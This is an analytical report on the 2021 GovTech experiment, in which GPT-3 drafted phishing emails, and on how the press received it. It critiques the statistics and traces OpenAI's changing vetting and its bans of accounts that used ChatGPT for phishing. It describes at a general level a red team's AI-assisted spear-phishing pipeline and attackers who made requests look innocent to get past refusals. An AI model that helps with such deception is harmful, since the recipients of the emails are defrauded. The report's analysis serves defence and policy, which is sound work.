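# How the press and security community received the 2021 GovTech GPT-3 phishing experiment

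## The 2021 experiment and what its figures show

In August 2021, four security specialists at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) described a phishing experiment at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences in Las Vegas. They had drafted some of the emails with GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI had offered to developers since June 2020. GovTech staff had written the rest by hand. Across three tests, the GPT-3 emails drew more clicks than the staff-written ones, but the result rests on small numbers, 152 people and 28 clicks. Technology journalists and security writers picked up the story within days, and researchers have since tested versions of the claim several times.

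Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, hand over data or run malicious software. Mass phishing sends the same message to everyone in a group, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, which normally takes research and time. Many organisations test their defences with a red team, staff who have permission to attack their own or a client's organisation. Phishing exercises are usually scored by click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. GovTech's red team was already running such exercises by 2019, when the agency described staff posing as hackers by email, text message and phone (*How the government chief information security officer keeps cyberspace secure*).

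Eugene Lim led the phishing research, according to his speaker biography, CS Hub's *Eugene Lim*. Known online as spaceraccoon, he hunts for software vulnerabilities and has since written a book on finding them, *From Day Zero to Zero Day* (2025). His colleagues were Glenice Tan and Tan Kee Hock, who did red-team work, and Timothy Lee, who specialised in mobile phone security. The listing for Tan and Lim's *Turing in a Box* (2021) dates the Black Hat talk to 5 August; the slides are dated 6 August, which it already was in Singapore. The second talk, DEF CON's *Hacking Humans with AI as a Service* (2021), followed a day later. On the title slide of the Black Hat deck, *Turing in a Box* (2021), Lim, Tan and colleagues asked that nobody attribute the material to any entity, so this report uses "the GovTech experiment" only as a label and does not imply that the agency endorsed the findings.

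The team was interested less in GPT-3 itself than in how easy it had become to use. With AI-as-a-service, a provider runs AI models and rents them to customers over the internet. The alternatives were to train a model or to download an open-weight one, whose files anyone can run on their own computers without the developer's supervision. Lim and colleagues estimated that training GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, took $43,000 and more than a week of computing. Renting GPT-3 cost six cents per thousand tokens (fragments of words) and took under a minute. A provider can also refuse to rent to a customer, and the team discussed at length the vetting of customers, meaning a provider's checks on who they are and what they intend to do.

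### A red team with some of the work automated

To write a spear-phishing email by hand, a red team first researches the target and then writes something the target might fall for. The GovTech team replaced each step with a rented service. Humantic AI, a product for sales staff and recruiters, took public material such as a LinkedIn profile and returned a personality assessment with advice on how to approach the person. The team turned that advice into plain-language instructions, and a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions drafted the email.

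People then chose among the drafts and corrected them. In the slides, the team called the first outputs "impressive but unreliable". GPT-3 had invented a link, given a date that had already passed and blanked out an email address. It had also brought in Singapore's data-protection law after being told only that the target was in Singapore. SC World's *AI-as-a-service tools craft spear-phishing emails with minimal human input* reports that Lim singled out this detail in his talk. Because security staff edited the "AI emails" that GPT-3 drafted, the experiment strictly compares a red team with a language model to a red team without one.

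Lim told the Black Hat audience that the arrangement saved manpower and time, and called these improvements qualitative. The savings may matter more to an attacker than a click rate a few percentage points higher, but Lim's claim about them is separate from the claim about which emails worked better.

### The results

The team ran three authorised campaigns between February and April 2021. Each began with mass phishing: one email, adapted to the organisation but not to any individual, went to everyone in the group. People who clicked moved on to a second round, in which the team tried to collect their login details. The same people received both a human-written email and a GPT-3 email. In a white paper that accompanied the Black Hat talk in August 2021, also called *Turing in a Box*, Lim, Tan, Tan and Lee gave these figures for the first round:

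| Campaign | People | Clicks on the GPT-3 email | Clicks on the human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 (20%) | 0 |
| B | 117 | 10 (8.5%) | 11 (9.4%) |
| C | 10 | 2 (20%) | 0 |
| Total | 152 | 17 (11.2%) | 11 (7.2%) |

The slides on Black Hat's own site agree with the white paper where the two overlap. They list the same group sizes, and they show 5, 10 and 2 people entering the second round for the AI, which matches the first-round clicks. SC World also reported one very narrow win for the manual emails, which fits the score of 11 to 10 in campaign B. (A press account quoted on OpenAI's developer forum, in *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails*, put the number of recipients at 200.)

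Neither kind of email drew an especially high click rate. The team's slides cite a 2020 benchmark from Terranova Security, a training company, in which 19.8% of employees clicked. The GPT-3 emails reached that rate in the two small groups but fell well short of it in the large one.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Over all three campaigns, the GPT-3 emails led by six clicks, or 3.9 percentage points. One way to judge this lead is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large if the two kinds of email were equally good.

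If they are equally good, the best estimate of the common click rate is 28 clicks out of 304 emails, or 9.2%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two groups of 152 would bounce around by luck, is then

√(0.092 × 0.908 × (1/152 + 1/152)) ≈ 0.033,

or 3.3 percentage points. The observed gap is about 1.2 times that. Luck would produce a gap of this size or larger, in one direction or the other, about 23% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5% before they rule chance out.

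This test is rough because it treats the 304 emails as if they had gone to 304 different people, when 152 people each received two. A paired test, which counts only the people who clicked one email and ignored the other, suits that design better. The click totals limit how many people did that but do not give the exact number. Nobody in campaigns A and C clicked the human-written email, so anyone who clicked both emails must have been in campaign B, and at most ten people could have done so.

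- If nobody clicked both emails, the score is 17 to 11. A fair coin tossed 28 times splits at least that unevenly about 34% of the time.
- If ten people clicked both, the score shrinks to 7 to 1, and the corresponding figure is 7%.

So even the overlap most favourable to GPT-3 leaves the result short of the usual threshold, though 7% would be suggestive.

The experiment was too small to rule out chance or to show that the emails were equally good. On the rough test, the data are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 2.5 percentage points to an AI lead of about 10. An experiment would need roughly 840 people for each kind of email to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11.2% against 7.2%. By comparison, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) had 7,700 participants.

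In campaign B, which supplied more than three quarters of the recipients, the human email got one more click than GPT-3's. GPT-3's overall lead comes entirely from the 35 people in campaigns A and C, where it won by seven clicks to none. That result would pass the coin test on its own (about 1.6%), but singling out those two campaigns after seeing that the AI won them biases the test in its favor.

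Each campaign used one mass email per side, so the experiment compared only three GPT-3 emails with three human ones. Zero clicks from 35 people may mean that language models write better phishing emails than red teams do, or equally that two particular human emails were poor. No statistical test on the clicks can tell these explanations apart.

### What the design left uncompared

The team sent the human-written emails first and the GPT-3 emails weeks later. This order could have hurt the GPT-3 emails' results, since people who have recently received one simulated attack may be warier of the next. The team's slides cite a finding by the security company PhishMe that susceptibility falls after four simulations. The order could also have helped the GPT-3 emails, because the staff who edited them had already had the chance to see the earlier emails fail. Sending each kind of email first to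 a random half of the group would have dealt with both possibilities.

The second round is harder to interpret but matters more, because it is the only part of the experiment that involved spear phishing. The personalised GPT-3 emails went only to the 17 people who had already clicked a GPT-3 email. Lim told Black Hat that personalisation took the pipeline "up to 60% clicks in the first engagement". Five people were left in that engagement, so 60% is three of them. SC World also reported that up to 80% went on to fill in a form. In groups of these sizes, that rate can describe ten people at most, and it fits four out of five. Because these people had just clicked on a phishing email, a high rate among them is weak evidence about the other 135 recipients. Nobody sent the same 17 an unpersonalised email for comparison, so the rate is not a measure of how much the personalisation added.

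There is also no human figure to compare it with. The team noted on the slides that, because of the poor first-round results, the human second round "did not involve spear phishing", and left it out of the comparison. Although the talk was about targeted phishing, its only direct comparison was of untargeted emails. The experiment did not test whether GPT-3 wrote better spear-phishing emails than GovTech's staff.

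One flaw, however, probably reduced the AI's successes. Browsers flagged the domain behind some of the AI emails as unsafe and showed security warnings. The size of the effect is unknown, so the AI's figures could be too low as well as too high.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021), in *Using AI to Scale Spear Phishing*, quoted a news report that described two more limits of the experiment. The recipients were similar in employment and location, so the result may not apply to other people. Office insiders also produced both kinds of email, whereas a real attacker would usually have to guess the right tone from outside. This second limit could matter a lot for the AI emails in particular, because the staff edited them so much.

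### "Outperformed" or "matched or exceeded"

The team described its result differently in different places. In the Black Hat abstract, Tan and Lim wrote that AI-generated phishing content "outperformed" content that red-team staff had created manually. On stage, Lim said that the pipeline "significantly outperformed" the manual workflow in two engagements out of three. On the slides, the team wrote that the pipeline had performed better "despite testing limitations". In the white paper, they wrote "matched or exceeded". In the DEF CON abstract, the team made no comparison with human writers and described only "persuasive" emails and a pipeline that it had deployed successfully.

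"Matched or exceeded" fits the table best, if 10 clicks against 11 counts as a match. "Outperformed" is true of the totals in these three campaigns but misleading as a general statement about GPT-3. "Significantly" is the riskiest word, because listeners with a research background would take it to mean that a statistical test had ruled out chance. Lim was probably using it in the everyday sense, about scores of 5 to 0 and 2 to 0. Many more people read a conference abstract than a white paper, and here the abstract had the stronger wording.

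### Detecting machine-written text, and the repeat that was planned

The team also ran a small test of whether software could recognise AI-written text. It built on GLTR, a 2019 tool that uses one language model to examine text that may have come from another. At each point in a passage, the model ranks the words that might come next. Machine-written text tends to use words near the top of the ranking more often than human writing does. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush found in *GLTR* that highlighting these patterns raised the share of fake texts that human readers caught from 54% to 72%.

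Lim and colleagues used GPT-3 to do the ranking. Their human-written samples fell outside the model's top 100 predictions 7.23 times as often as the samples from GPT-3. The ratio was 4.57 against GPT-2 and 2.88 against a version of GPT-2 with extra training on particular texts, which suggests that fairly ordinary customisation weakens the signal. These ratios are averages over sets of samples, so they do not show how often a filter would miss a machine-written email or block a legitimate one, and a short email that a person has edited is harder to classify than raw output. In the abstract, the team promised a framework to "accurately distinguish" human from machine text, but by the end of the slides they were calling current approaches "brittle and model-dependent".

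Some later researchers have asked the more useful question of whether an email is phishing, regardless of who or what wrote it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified 97.25% of 363 phishing emails. It mislabeled none of the legitimate emails as phishing, but the set contained only 18 of them.

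The GovTech team said it planned to repeat the phishing experiment, but it does not appear to have published a repeat. GovTech's chapter on its 2023 AI-security projects in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023* (2024) mentions no new phishing trial. By then, the work had moved to attacks on AI systems themselves: using one language model to make another misbehave, planting hidden triggers in models, and fooling image classifiers.

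## How the press and security commentators reported it in August 2021

Most of the coverage drew on Lily Hay Newman's article "AI Wrote Better Phishing Emails Than Humans in a Recent Test", which Wired published during the week of the conferences. Over the following weeks, bloggers, podcasters and trade sites quoted or paraphrased it. The trade publication SC World worked from the Black Hat talk instead. Few writers, if any, seem to have checked either account against the team's slides, which list the size of every group.

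### The Wired article

The headline is more careful than it looks, since it refers to a single test and the GPT-3 emails did get more clicks across the three campaigns, 17 to 11. But "AI wrote" gives GPT-3 too much credit, because GovTech staff had picked and corrected the drafts. The "humans" were one red team that wrote three emails.

*Linked*, by the blogger Mike McBride, and the forum post *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails* both reproduce the same three sentences from Newman's summary of the experiment. In them, Newman wrote that the team had sent targeted phishing emails to 200 colleagues, some written by the team and some by an AI service, and that more people clicked on the AI's emails "by a significant margin".

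The figure of 200 is wrong but does little harm. The team counted 152 people, which Lim and colleagues gave on one slide as ">100 targets", and it is unclear where 200 came from. The word "significant" is a bit worse, because the summary applies it to the whole experiment, including the large campaign that the AI narrowly lost. Lim had said "significantly" on stage about two of the three campaigns, and Newman may have picked the word up from there.

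The main problem is the word "targeted". Anyone who read only the summary would conclude that GPT-3 had beaten security professionals at spear phishing, a comparison the team never made.

Newman did report limits in the passage Schneier quoted on his blog on 13 August. She wrote that the researchers saw the experiment as "just a first step" with a relatively small sample, and she added the caveats about similar recipients and insider authors. These were sensible warnings about how far the result would generalise, but they would not have helped a reader notice that the comparison was of mass phishing.

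McBride and the forum poster copied the result from Newman's article without the caveats. Schneier copied the caveats, but his extract mentions the clicks only in passing. None of the three posts included a click rate.

### SC World's account of the talk

SC World reported on the talk a week after Black Hat and gave more detail about the method. More importantly, it reported that people still had to edit the drafts, and it listed the mistakes. In the passage that Schneier quoted, Newman described a pipeline that "groomed and refined the emails" by running them through several services, which sounds automatic. SC World argued that fixing the mistakes would take a criminal far less work than researching the target and writing the whole email by hand. That seems likely, although the team published no timings.

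SC World also reported a benefit that the other accounts missed. Lim told the audience that the quality of the work no longer depended on an individual operator's "skill sets and predispositions". If so, GPT-3 helps weak writers more than strong ones, and the experiment was poorly suited to showing this because it compared GPT-3 with professionals. But the same professionals also edited GPT-3's drafts, so the quality still depended partly on their skill.

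The figures were the part of SC World's article that readers were most likely to misunderstand. The article reported "up to 60% clicks" and form-filling rates of up to 80%, but no group sizes. The white paper's figures show that the 60% was three people out of five, and the 80% matches four out of five. With three clicks from five people, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying click rate runs from about 15% to about 95%.

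"Up to" makes this worse because it gives only the highest click rate among several very small groups. If each of the 17 people in the second round had only a 30% chance of clicking, at least one of the three groups, of five, ten and two people, would still reach 60% about 27% of the time. SC World didn't print either of the first-round rates, which were based on far more people.

SC World also repeatedly called the recipients volunteers. That would be a serious weakness if it were true, since people who have signed up for a phishing study know that something is coming. The team's own descriptions do not support it. In the white paper, the team described authorised engagements whose clients knew about them, on the slides "authorised simulated phishing exercises", and in the DEF CON listing "multiple authorized phishing campaigns". In an exercise like that, the organisation consents and the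 employees normally get no warning. The mistake therefore made the experiment look less realistic than it was, while raising fewer questions about the people who had not agreed to take part. (SC World also spelled Lim's name "Lin".)

### How the later retellings drifted

The security newsletter CyberTalk had reported the experiment by 9 August, and Analytics Drift, a technology news site, did so later in the month. On 26 August, Entrepreneur India published *AI Is Slowly Outperforming Human-written Phishing Emails* by Ramachandran, a security officer. On 31 August, the daily podcast of The CyberWire (2021) discussed Newman's article by name. All four gave the number of recipients as 200 or more, which suggests a common source, so they should not count as four independent confirmations.

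| Account | Recipients | Result as described |
|---|---|---|
| The team's white paper | 152 | 17 clicks on the GPT-3 emails, 11 on the human ones |
| CyberTalk | 200 | A "larger percentage" clicked on the AI emails |
| Analytics Drift | 200 | Most employees fell for the AI email |
| Ramachandran | More than 200 | The AI emails' success rate was "much higher" |
| The CyberWire | 200 | The AI emails were "more effective" |

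CyberTalk's wording is accurate for the totals, but it didn't mention that the sample was small. MediaPost didn't either. It gave the experiment two sentences and reported that the AI emails "outperformed" the human ones.

Analytics Drift made the plainest error when it reported that most people clicked the GPT-3 email. In the first round, 17 people out of 152 clicked on one, so about 89% did not. Even in the two campaigns where GPT-3 did best, four people in five ignored its email. The writer may have misread "more people" as "most people". The same article wrongly placed the conferences in Los Angeles instead of Las Vegas and said the team had tools that "surpass human intelligence to a certain extent", a claim for which the experiment offers no evidence.

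Ramachandran's "much higher" is arguable. The GPT-3 emails drew about 55% more clicks than the human ones, but the difference was only six clicks. His claim about scale is harder to defend. He wrote that the team had shown AI could support spear phishing "at a devastating scale", and later that it had generated targeted emails "on a massive scale at once". The team sent personalised emails to 17 people. It warned that rented AI could speed up malicious campaigns, but Ramachandran presented this forecast as a finding.

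Ramachandran also missed Lim's point about cost. Analytics Drift quoted Lim as saying that training a good model takes millions of dollars, whereas renting one costs "a couple of cents" and so "lowers the barrier of entry to a much bigger audience". Lim was worried about people who could never build a model themselves. Ramachandran described an attacker who would first have to build a model and turn it into a service, and would save time after that.

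Wired reported in its headline that AI "wrote" better emails in one test. Ramachandran presented that single result as an ability in a subheading ("can write") and as a trend in his title ("is slowly outperforming").

The CyberWire covered the experiment more cautiously than the table suggests. Its host, Dave Bittner, previewed the segment as being about "the superiority of AI-generated phishing emails", but his guest, Joe Carrigan of the Johns Hopkins University Information Security Institute, twice mentioned the small sample and said the subject needed further study. Carrigan did get the design wrong. He described 200 human-written emails and another 200 spear-phishing emails from GPT-3, as if the staff had composed each one separately, but the first round used one email of each kind per campaign.

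### What commentators made of it

The expert response was fairly thin. Schneier and Carrigan were the best-known specialists to discuss the experiment, and it does not appear to have prompted a discussion among programmers on Hacker News or Slashdot. Last Week in AI's *Fabricated AI Research, AI Phishing Emails, AI Package Theft Detection* (2021) listed it among six stories. In mid-September, Security Serengeti's podcast episode *Spearphishing with AI, Recruiting Cyber Talent* (2021) discussed the talk, with Schneier's post as its main article. Those who responded had several different ideas about why the experiment mattered.

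Schneier wrote that the danger of AI-generated emails was that they "can be generated at much greater scale". He thought it didn't matter whether they beat human-written ones. Spear phishing takes time and creativity, so attackers have had to save it for valuable targets. If a machine can do the research and the writing, attackers can target everybody else the same way, using emails that need only be about as good as a person's. This argument holds despite the experiment's statistical weakness, because it doesn't depend on GPT-3 having outperformed human writers.

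How much GPT-3 saves an attacker depends on how much human work is left. Suppose a tailored email succeeds one time in ten and takes an hour to write by hand, at $20 an hour. The attacker breaks even only if a success is worth $200. If GPT-3 drafts the email for two cents and nobody checks it, the figure falls to 20 cents. If somebody spends five minutes correcting each draft, it is about $17, which is still a big drop, but nearly all of the remaining cost is the editing. The GovTech team edited its drafts, so it had not shown that unedited emails, the cheapest option, would work. Schneier allowed for this to some extent when he wrote that it was "just a matter of time" before the method became really effective, particularly in combination with synthetic voices and video. In *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (2024), Schneier and two co-authors expected both to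 increase.

CyberTalk made a related argument, that an attacker needs only one victim to get into a network. The figures from the large campaign support this. The click rate was 8.5% for GPT-3's email and 9.4% for the human one. If people decide independently, an email to an office of 30 would get at least one click about 93% of the time at GPT-3's rate and about 95% at the human rate, so the difference hardly matters to an attacker who needs one click.

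Some readers of Schneier's blog were unimpressed. One, who posted as "echo", called such schemes "old paint on a new fence" and argued that controls on the flood of messages would prevent the problem of scale. The argument has some merit, because a limit on how many emails a sender can get through works the same way whoever wrote them. But filters that look for many copies of one message are less useful against personalised emails, which are all different and were what worried Schneier.

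David Leppik doubted that the research helped anyone. He wrote that any criminal who already used templates and had heard of GPT-3 would think of using it for phishing, so attackers learned nothing from the demonstration. When another reader asked why such research was even allowed, a commenter called Thumbo answered that somebody would do it anyway, and that publishing it let people start looking for a defence. Leppik's premise partly supports Thumbo's argument. If criminals already have the idea, publication does little harm, and defenders are the ones who stand to learn from it, though how much they learned from so small a test is debatable.

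Several comments were about trust. One predicted that careful people would stop believing emails and confirm everything by phone or in person. Clive Robinson, a regular on the blog, had already seen the difficulty: people recognise a boss by face or voice, and Schneier had just suggested that machines would soon fake both. A commenter named Jerry feared a slower kind of damage, in which people become so suspicious that they stop answering genuine messages from businesses. (Eleven of the 19 comments were about other things, among them quantum cryptography and whether AI should practise law.)

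Carrigan did not expect AI to become a big problem for ordinary phishing, because the model needs information about its target to be effective, but he found it significant that AI wrote more effective spear-phishing emails. That was a reasonable inference from Newman's summary, but it is nearly the opposite of what the data allow, since the only head-to-head results come from mass phishing. His general argument may still be right, and Bittner gave an economic case for it. Data brokers sell personal details, and if those details and the AI service are both cheap enough, tailoring emails to ordinary people becomes profitable.

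McBride wanted organisations to stop teaching staff that poor writing and generic text are signs of phishing, because both were "going away fast". This was probably the most practical response anyone had in August 2021. It depends only on GPT-3 being able to write fluently, which it did, and not on it beating a red team. Clumsy writing is still a reason for suspicion, but it is harmful for people to conclude that a well-written email is safe. The uncorrected GPT-3 drafts contained a made-up link and a date in the past, so checking the details of a message would have caught errors that checking its grammar would have missed.

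Only the forum poster tried to explain why the AI emails had done better. In *OpenAI wrote better spear-phishing emails*, the poster suggested that language models explore possible phrasings more widely than people do and so produce some that nobody has seen before. These would look more genuine to staff who know both office boilerplate and phishing boilerplate. The team's own detection test counts against the idea that GPT-3 ranges more widely, since the human-written samples contained unexpected words far more often than GPT-3's did. Its emails could still have seemed new, because an email made of predictable words can be unlike any phishing email the recipient has seen in training. But GPT-3 should then have had an advantage in the largest campaign too, where it got one click fewer than the human-written emails. Chance could account for the whole gap, so there may have been no real difference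 to explain.

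## Usage policies and vetting: the team's warning, OpenAI's answer and what followed

The GovTech team worried less about OpenAI, which it thought controlled access to GPT-3 well, than about other providers. Few commentators discussed this, although it was the part of the talk with the most direct advice for AI companies.

On their slides, Lim and colleagues credited OpenAI with "strong processes". Developers had to apply to join a beta programme, give a good reason for wanting access, and wait between five days and six months for an answer. OpenAI then reviewed any application they built before it launched. More than 300 applications had gone live. OpenAI also published a list of disallowed uses and monitored for misuse.

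Other providers offered free demos that gave instant access without verifying even an email address, according to the slides. On stage, Lim said that many companies selling personality analysis also let anyone register right away, SC World reported. An attacker could therefore automate the research on a target without OpenAI's approval. In the white paper, the team added that commercial pressure could lead providers to loosen their controls.

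Timothy Lee told the audience that providers had to act as a first line of defence by screening customers, setting terms of use and keeping records that would make customers' activity possible to audit and trace. The slides link this advice to Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which the country's data-protection commission published in 2020. The white paper also refers to the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024.

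The Singapore framework is poorly suited to countering phishing because it mainly advises organisations that want to use AI responsibly. For example, it recommends that customers keep a "human in the loop" when AI supports a decision, but the GovTech pipeline already had a person who chose and corrected the phishing emails. The framework's duties on suppliers are more useful because an attacker cannot simply ignore them.

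### What OpenAI's review could catch

OpenAI responded to the experiment in a press statement quoted by Analytics Drift, writing that "we review every production use of GPT-3 before it goes live". The company also mentioned technical measures such as rate limits, which cap how much a customer can generate in a given time, and called the misuse of language models an industry-wide issue. Ramachandran paraphrased the statement more generously, writing that OpenAI also promised to monitor every request for access. He added that other providers offered easy free trials, an objection the team had also raised.

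There is no reason to doubt the statement, but it mostly concerned a different kind of risk, because "production use" meant a finished application with users. According to *Going live*, a chapter of a Packt book for developers from August 2021, OpenAI considered an application live once it served GPT-3's output to more than five people, colleagues included. Developers who went live without approval could lose their access immediately and perhaps permanently. Read literally, the rule might even cover an email to 117 people, but the review started only when a developer asked for one, and a phisher who pastes a draft into an ordinary email program has no reason to ask.

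These reviews relied heavily on the applicant's honesty. On OpenAI's form, applicants described the application, its users and its safeguards, and they sent a short video of each feature, which had to include a test with an irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two working days. The process could catch a careless product, such as a public website that would generate any text a user requested. OpenAI had singled out such open-ended applications as especially prone to misuse when it announced the service in 2020. But a few people using their own beta access in private would escape this kind of review.

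Such a group also faced the application to join the beta, the rate limits and the monitoring. The application was probably the biggest obstacle, because a wait of up to six months would hinder a criminal, even though inventing a respectable purpose would be easy.

Rate limits were a poor fit for a campaign of this size. The GovTech team needed about 20 finished emails, three for the mass rounds and 17 for the personalised ones. Suppose that each took ten attempts and that every attempt used 500 tokens, including the instructions. The whole job would come to

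20 × 10 × 500 = 100,000 tokens,

or $6 at the 2021 price. A legitimate developer testing a product could easily use more.

Monitoring had a better chance of catching the phishing emails in principle, since OpenAI had named spam and intentional deception as grounds for ending access. In practice, someone would have had to notice a handful of office emails among the work of tens of thousands of developers. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew what the GovTech team was doing. The campaigns were authorised, so their going ahead does not show that monitoring failed.

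### OpenAI drops its entry checks

Within 15 months of the talk, OpenAI removed most of the controls that the team had praised. The dates below come from its waitlist announcement (OpenAI, 2021), the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) and, for the last row, IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025).

| From | What a new developer needed |
|---|---|
| August 2021 | Approval to join the beta, then approval before launch |
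| 18 November 2021 | An account in a supported country, then approval before launch |
| 25 October 2022 | An account, then a form before launch, with no wait for an answer |
| 9 November 2022 | An account |
| April 2025 | An account, plus government ID for some of the more advanced models |

OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021 but kept the review before launch for almost another year. It said in its announcement that progress with safeguards had made the wider opening possible. The improvements it listed included a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Such models are useful to everyone, including phishers, and the GovTech team had used an early version of that kind of model to write its emails.

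OpenAI gave a fuller account four months later in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It wrote that it had ended the waitlist after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It had stopped "hundreds of actors", many of them for uses it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. It had also found that capping the length of GPT-3's output, which it had done out of concern about long disinformation articles, had little effect on policy violations. A phishing email would have fitted under most caps.

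Signing up was still slightly harder than on the services in the team's slides. In June 2022, according to a guide by the blogger Simon Willison, a new user had to be in a supported country and have a verified email address and a phone number that could receive text messages.

OpenAI's explanation for the last step, in November 2022, survives in a thread on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company expected automated and manual monitoring to be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, a chatbot that the public could use without building an application.

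The team had therefore guessed the direction of the change correctly, though it is harder to tell whether commercial pressure caused it. Reducing friction for customers is a commercial aim, but better detection could also have justified the change. Outsiders had little evidence to check whether detection had improved. In March 2022, OpenAI was still exploring whether to share statistics on safety incidents.

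Ending the pre-launch review probably made little difference to small phishing campaigns, because the review would have missed them. Ending the waitlist mattered more, because a banned phisher could now try again the same day with a new email address and phone number instead of going back into a queue.

### Identity checks for stronger models

OpenAI brought some vetting back in April 2025, when it began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use certain models. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it did so because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told IT Brew that the measure was a "baby step" and that anyone who thought it was enough had "a false sense of security".

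OpenAI's current rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, still apply only to some products and models. People who fail the check keep whatever access they already have. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect the most capable models, but it does little to prevent phishing, because less capable models can also write phishing emails.

Checks are stricter for people who want help with advanced security work. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme requires a government ID and a bank-style background check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individual members also need a physical security key, and *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* limits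 them to systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 lists a further tier, which requires separate approval and offers specially trained models for authorised penetration testing and red teaming. A red team like GovTech's would now have a formal way to request such access.

Two other changes come closer to what Lee asked for. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI encourages developers to attach an identifier to each request so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one end user of an application. Since 20 November 2026, companies have also needed OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, though ordinary applications that use the models for their own features do not need it. The rule brings back prior review for the businesses whose customers OpenAI would otherwise find hardest to identify. The same policy bans "deceit, fraud,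 scams, spam, or impersonation".

Google, too, says it mitigates abuse of Gemini, its family of models, "by disabling malicious accounts". In another report, it called language models "essential tools" for government-backed attackers, who use them for technical research, choosing targets and quickly writing phishing lures.

### The phishing accounts OpenAI banned in 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Cyber Operation* (2025), which described a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned after detecting their activity. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and worked on malicious software. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI thought the activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence.

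The users typically asked for a short, formal email from an invented academic, industry contact or conference organiser. They then had ChatGPT adjust the tone, swap in regional terms or mention a particular institution, but they left implausible contact information in the signatures.

OpenAI connected the accounts to a group that security companies already tracked. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That link suggests that at least some phishing had gone out before OpenAI made the connection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, Volexity, one of the companies tracking the group, also found strong evidence that it used language models. OpenAI closed the accounts and shared technical clues with others in the industry. It did not publish how many accounts there were,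 how long they had been active or whether anybody fell for the emails.

OpenAI concluded that its model had given the group no new offensive capability, only "incremental efficiency". This is less reassuring for phishing than for other attacks, because efficiency was what had worried Schneier. OpenAI said the group had gained speed, fluency and adaptation to local norms.

The case also helps explain why providers struggle to stop this kind of misuse earlier. In the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, so attackers made requests that looked innocent. A request to write a conference organiser's invitation is innocent if the user is the organiser, but the model usually cannot check. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in what a user does over time. An ID check at sign-up would not show whether a request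 was innocent either, although it would make it harder for a banned user to return.

Blocking whole countries has limits too. The same report describes Korean-language accounts that drafted phishing emails in the style of government offices and financial companies. The accounts' activity resembled that of known North Korean groups, though OpenAI could not confirm who ran them. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, so if the users did belong to one of these groups, they had found a way round the block.

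### Models outside any provider's control

All of these controls depend on the provider running the model. When somebody downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't see their requests or close their account. The user can also retrain the model to refuse less. In 2020, OpenAI wrote that one reason it sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model was that nobody can adjust access to an open model if harmful uses turn up later.

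In one of its slides, the GovTech team acknowledged the risk from open models by quoting the security researcher Phil Tully, who had warned at Black Hat the year before that sharing such models gives malicious users "a leg up". The team's focus on rented models made sense in 2021, but attackers need them less now. Czybik and colleagues, for instance, ran the models for their 2026 phishing study on their own machines.

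Vetting can still delay attackers who want something that only a few closed models can do, but writing persuasive email has not been in that category for some time. Stricter checks at OpenAI or Google would mostly change which model a determined phisher uses. The group in the October 2025 case had already asked ChatGPT about using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's downloadable model, apparently to collect targets from the web and write to each of them automatically. OpenAI could not tell whether the group did so.

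The best reply is that many attackers still use the big commercial services, where they can reveal their plans. OpenAI learned of the DeepSeek plan only because the group asked ChatGPT about it. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks for abuses ranging from scams to propaganda. Providers can also combine their findings. When Anthropic, a competitor, exposed an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI linked it to people it had banned from its own services the year before. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it publishes threat reports partly to share such insights, since attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

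Some banned users come back. One of the October 2025 cases was a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that OpenAI had disrupted before. When OpenAI acted against a Cambodian scam operation in August 2026, it banned the accounts and also blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

No one knows how much phishing this prevents. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. The estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and the figure excludes people who run models on their own computers.

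## Later tests of the claim, 2023 to 2026

Headlines about the GovTech experiment said that AI wrote better phishing emails than people. Schneier argued that AI would matter even if its emails were no better, because it could tailor them to far more people than a human writer could. Later experiments give the headlines' claim mixed support at best. They support Schneier's argument fairly well, although the gain from AI tailoring is smaller than reported in the largest test.

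### Small tests with conflicting results

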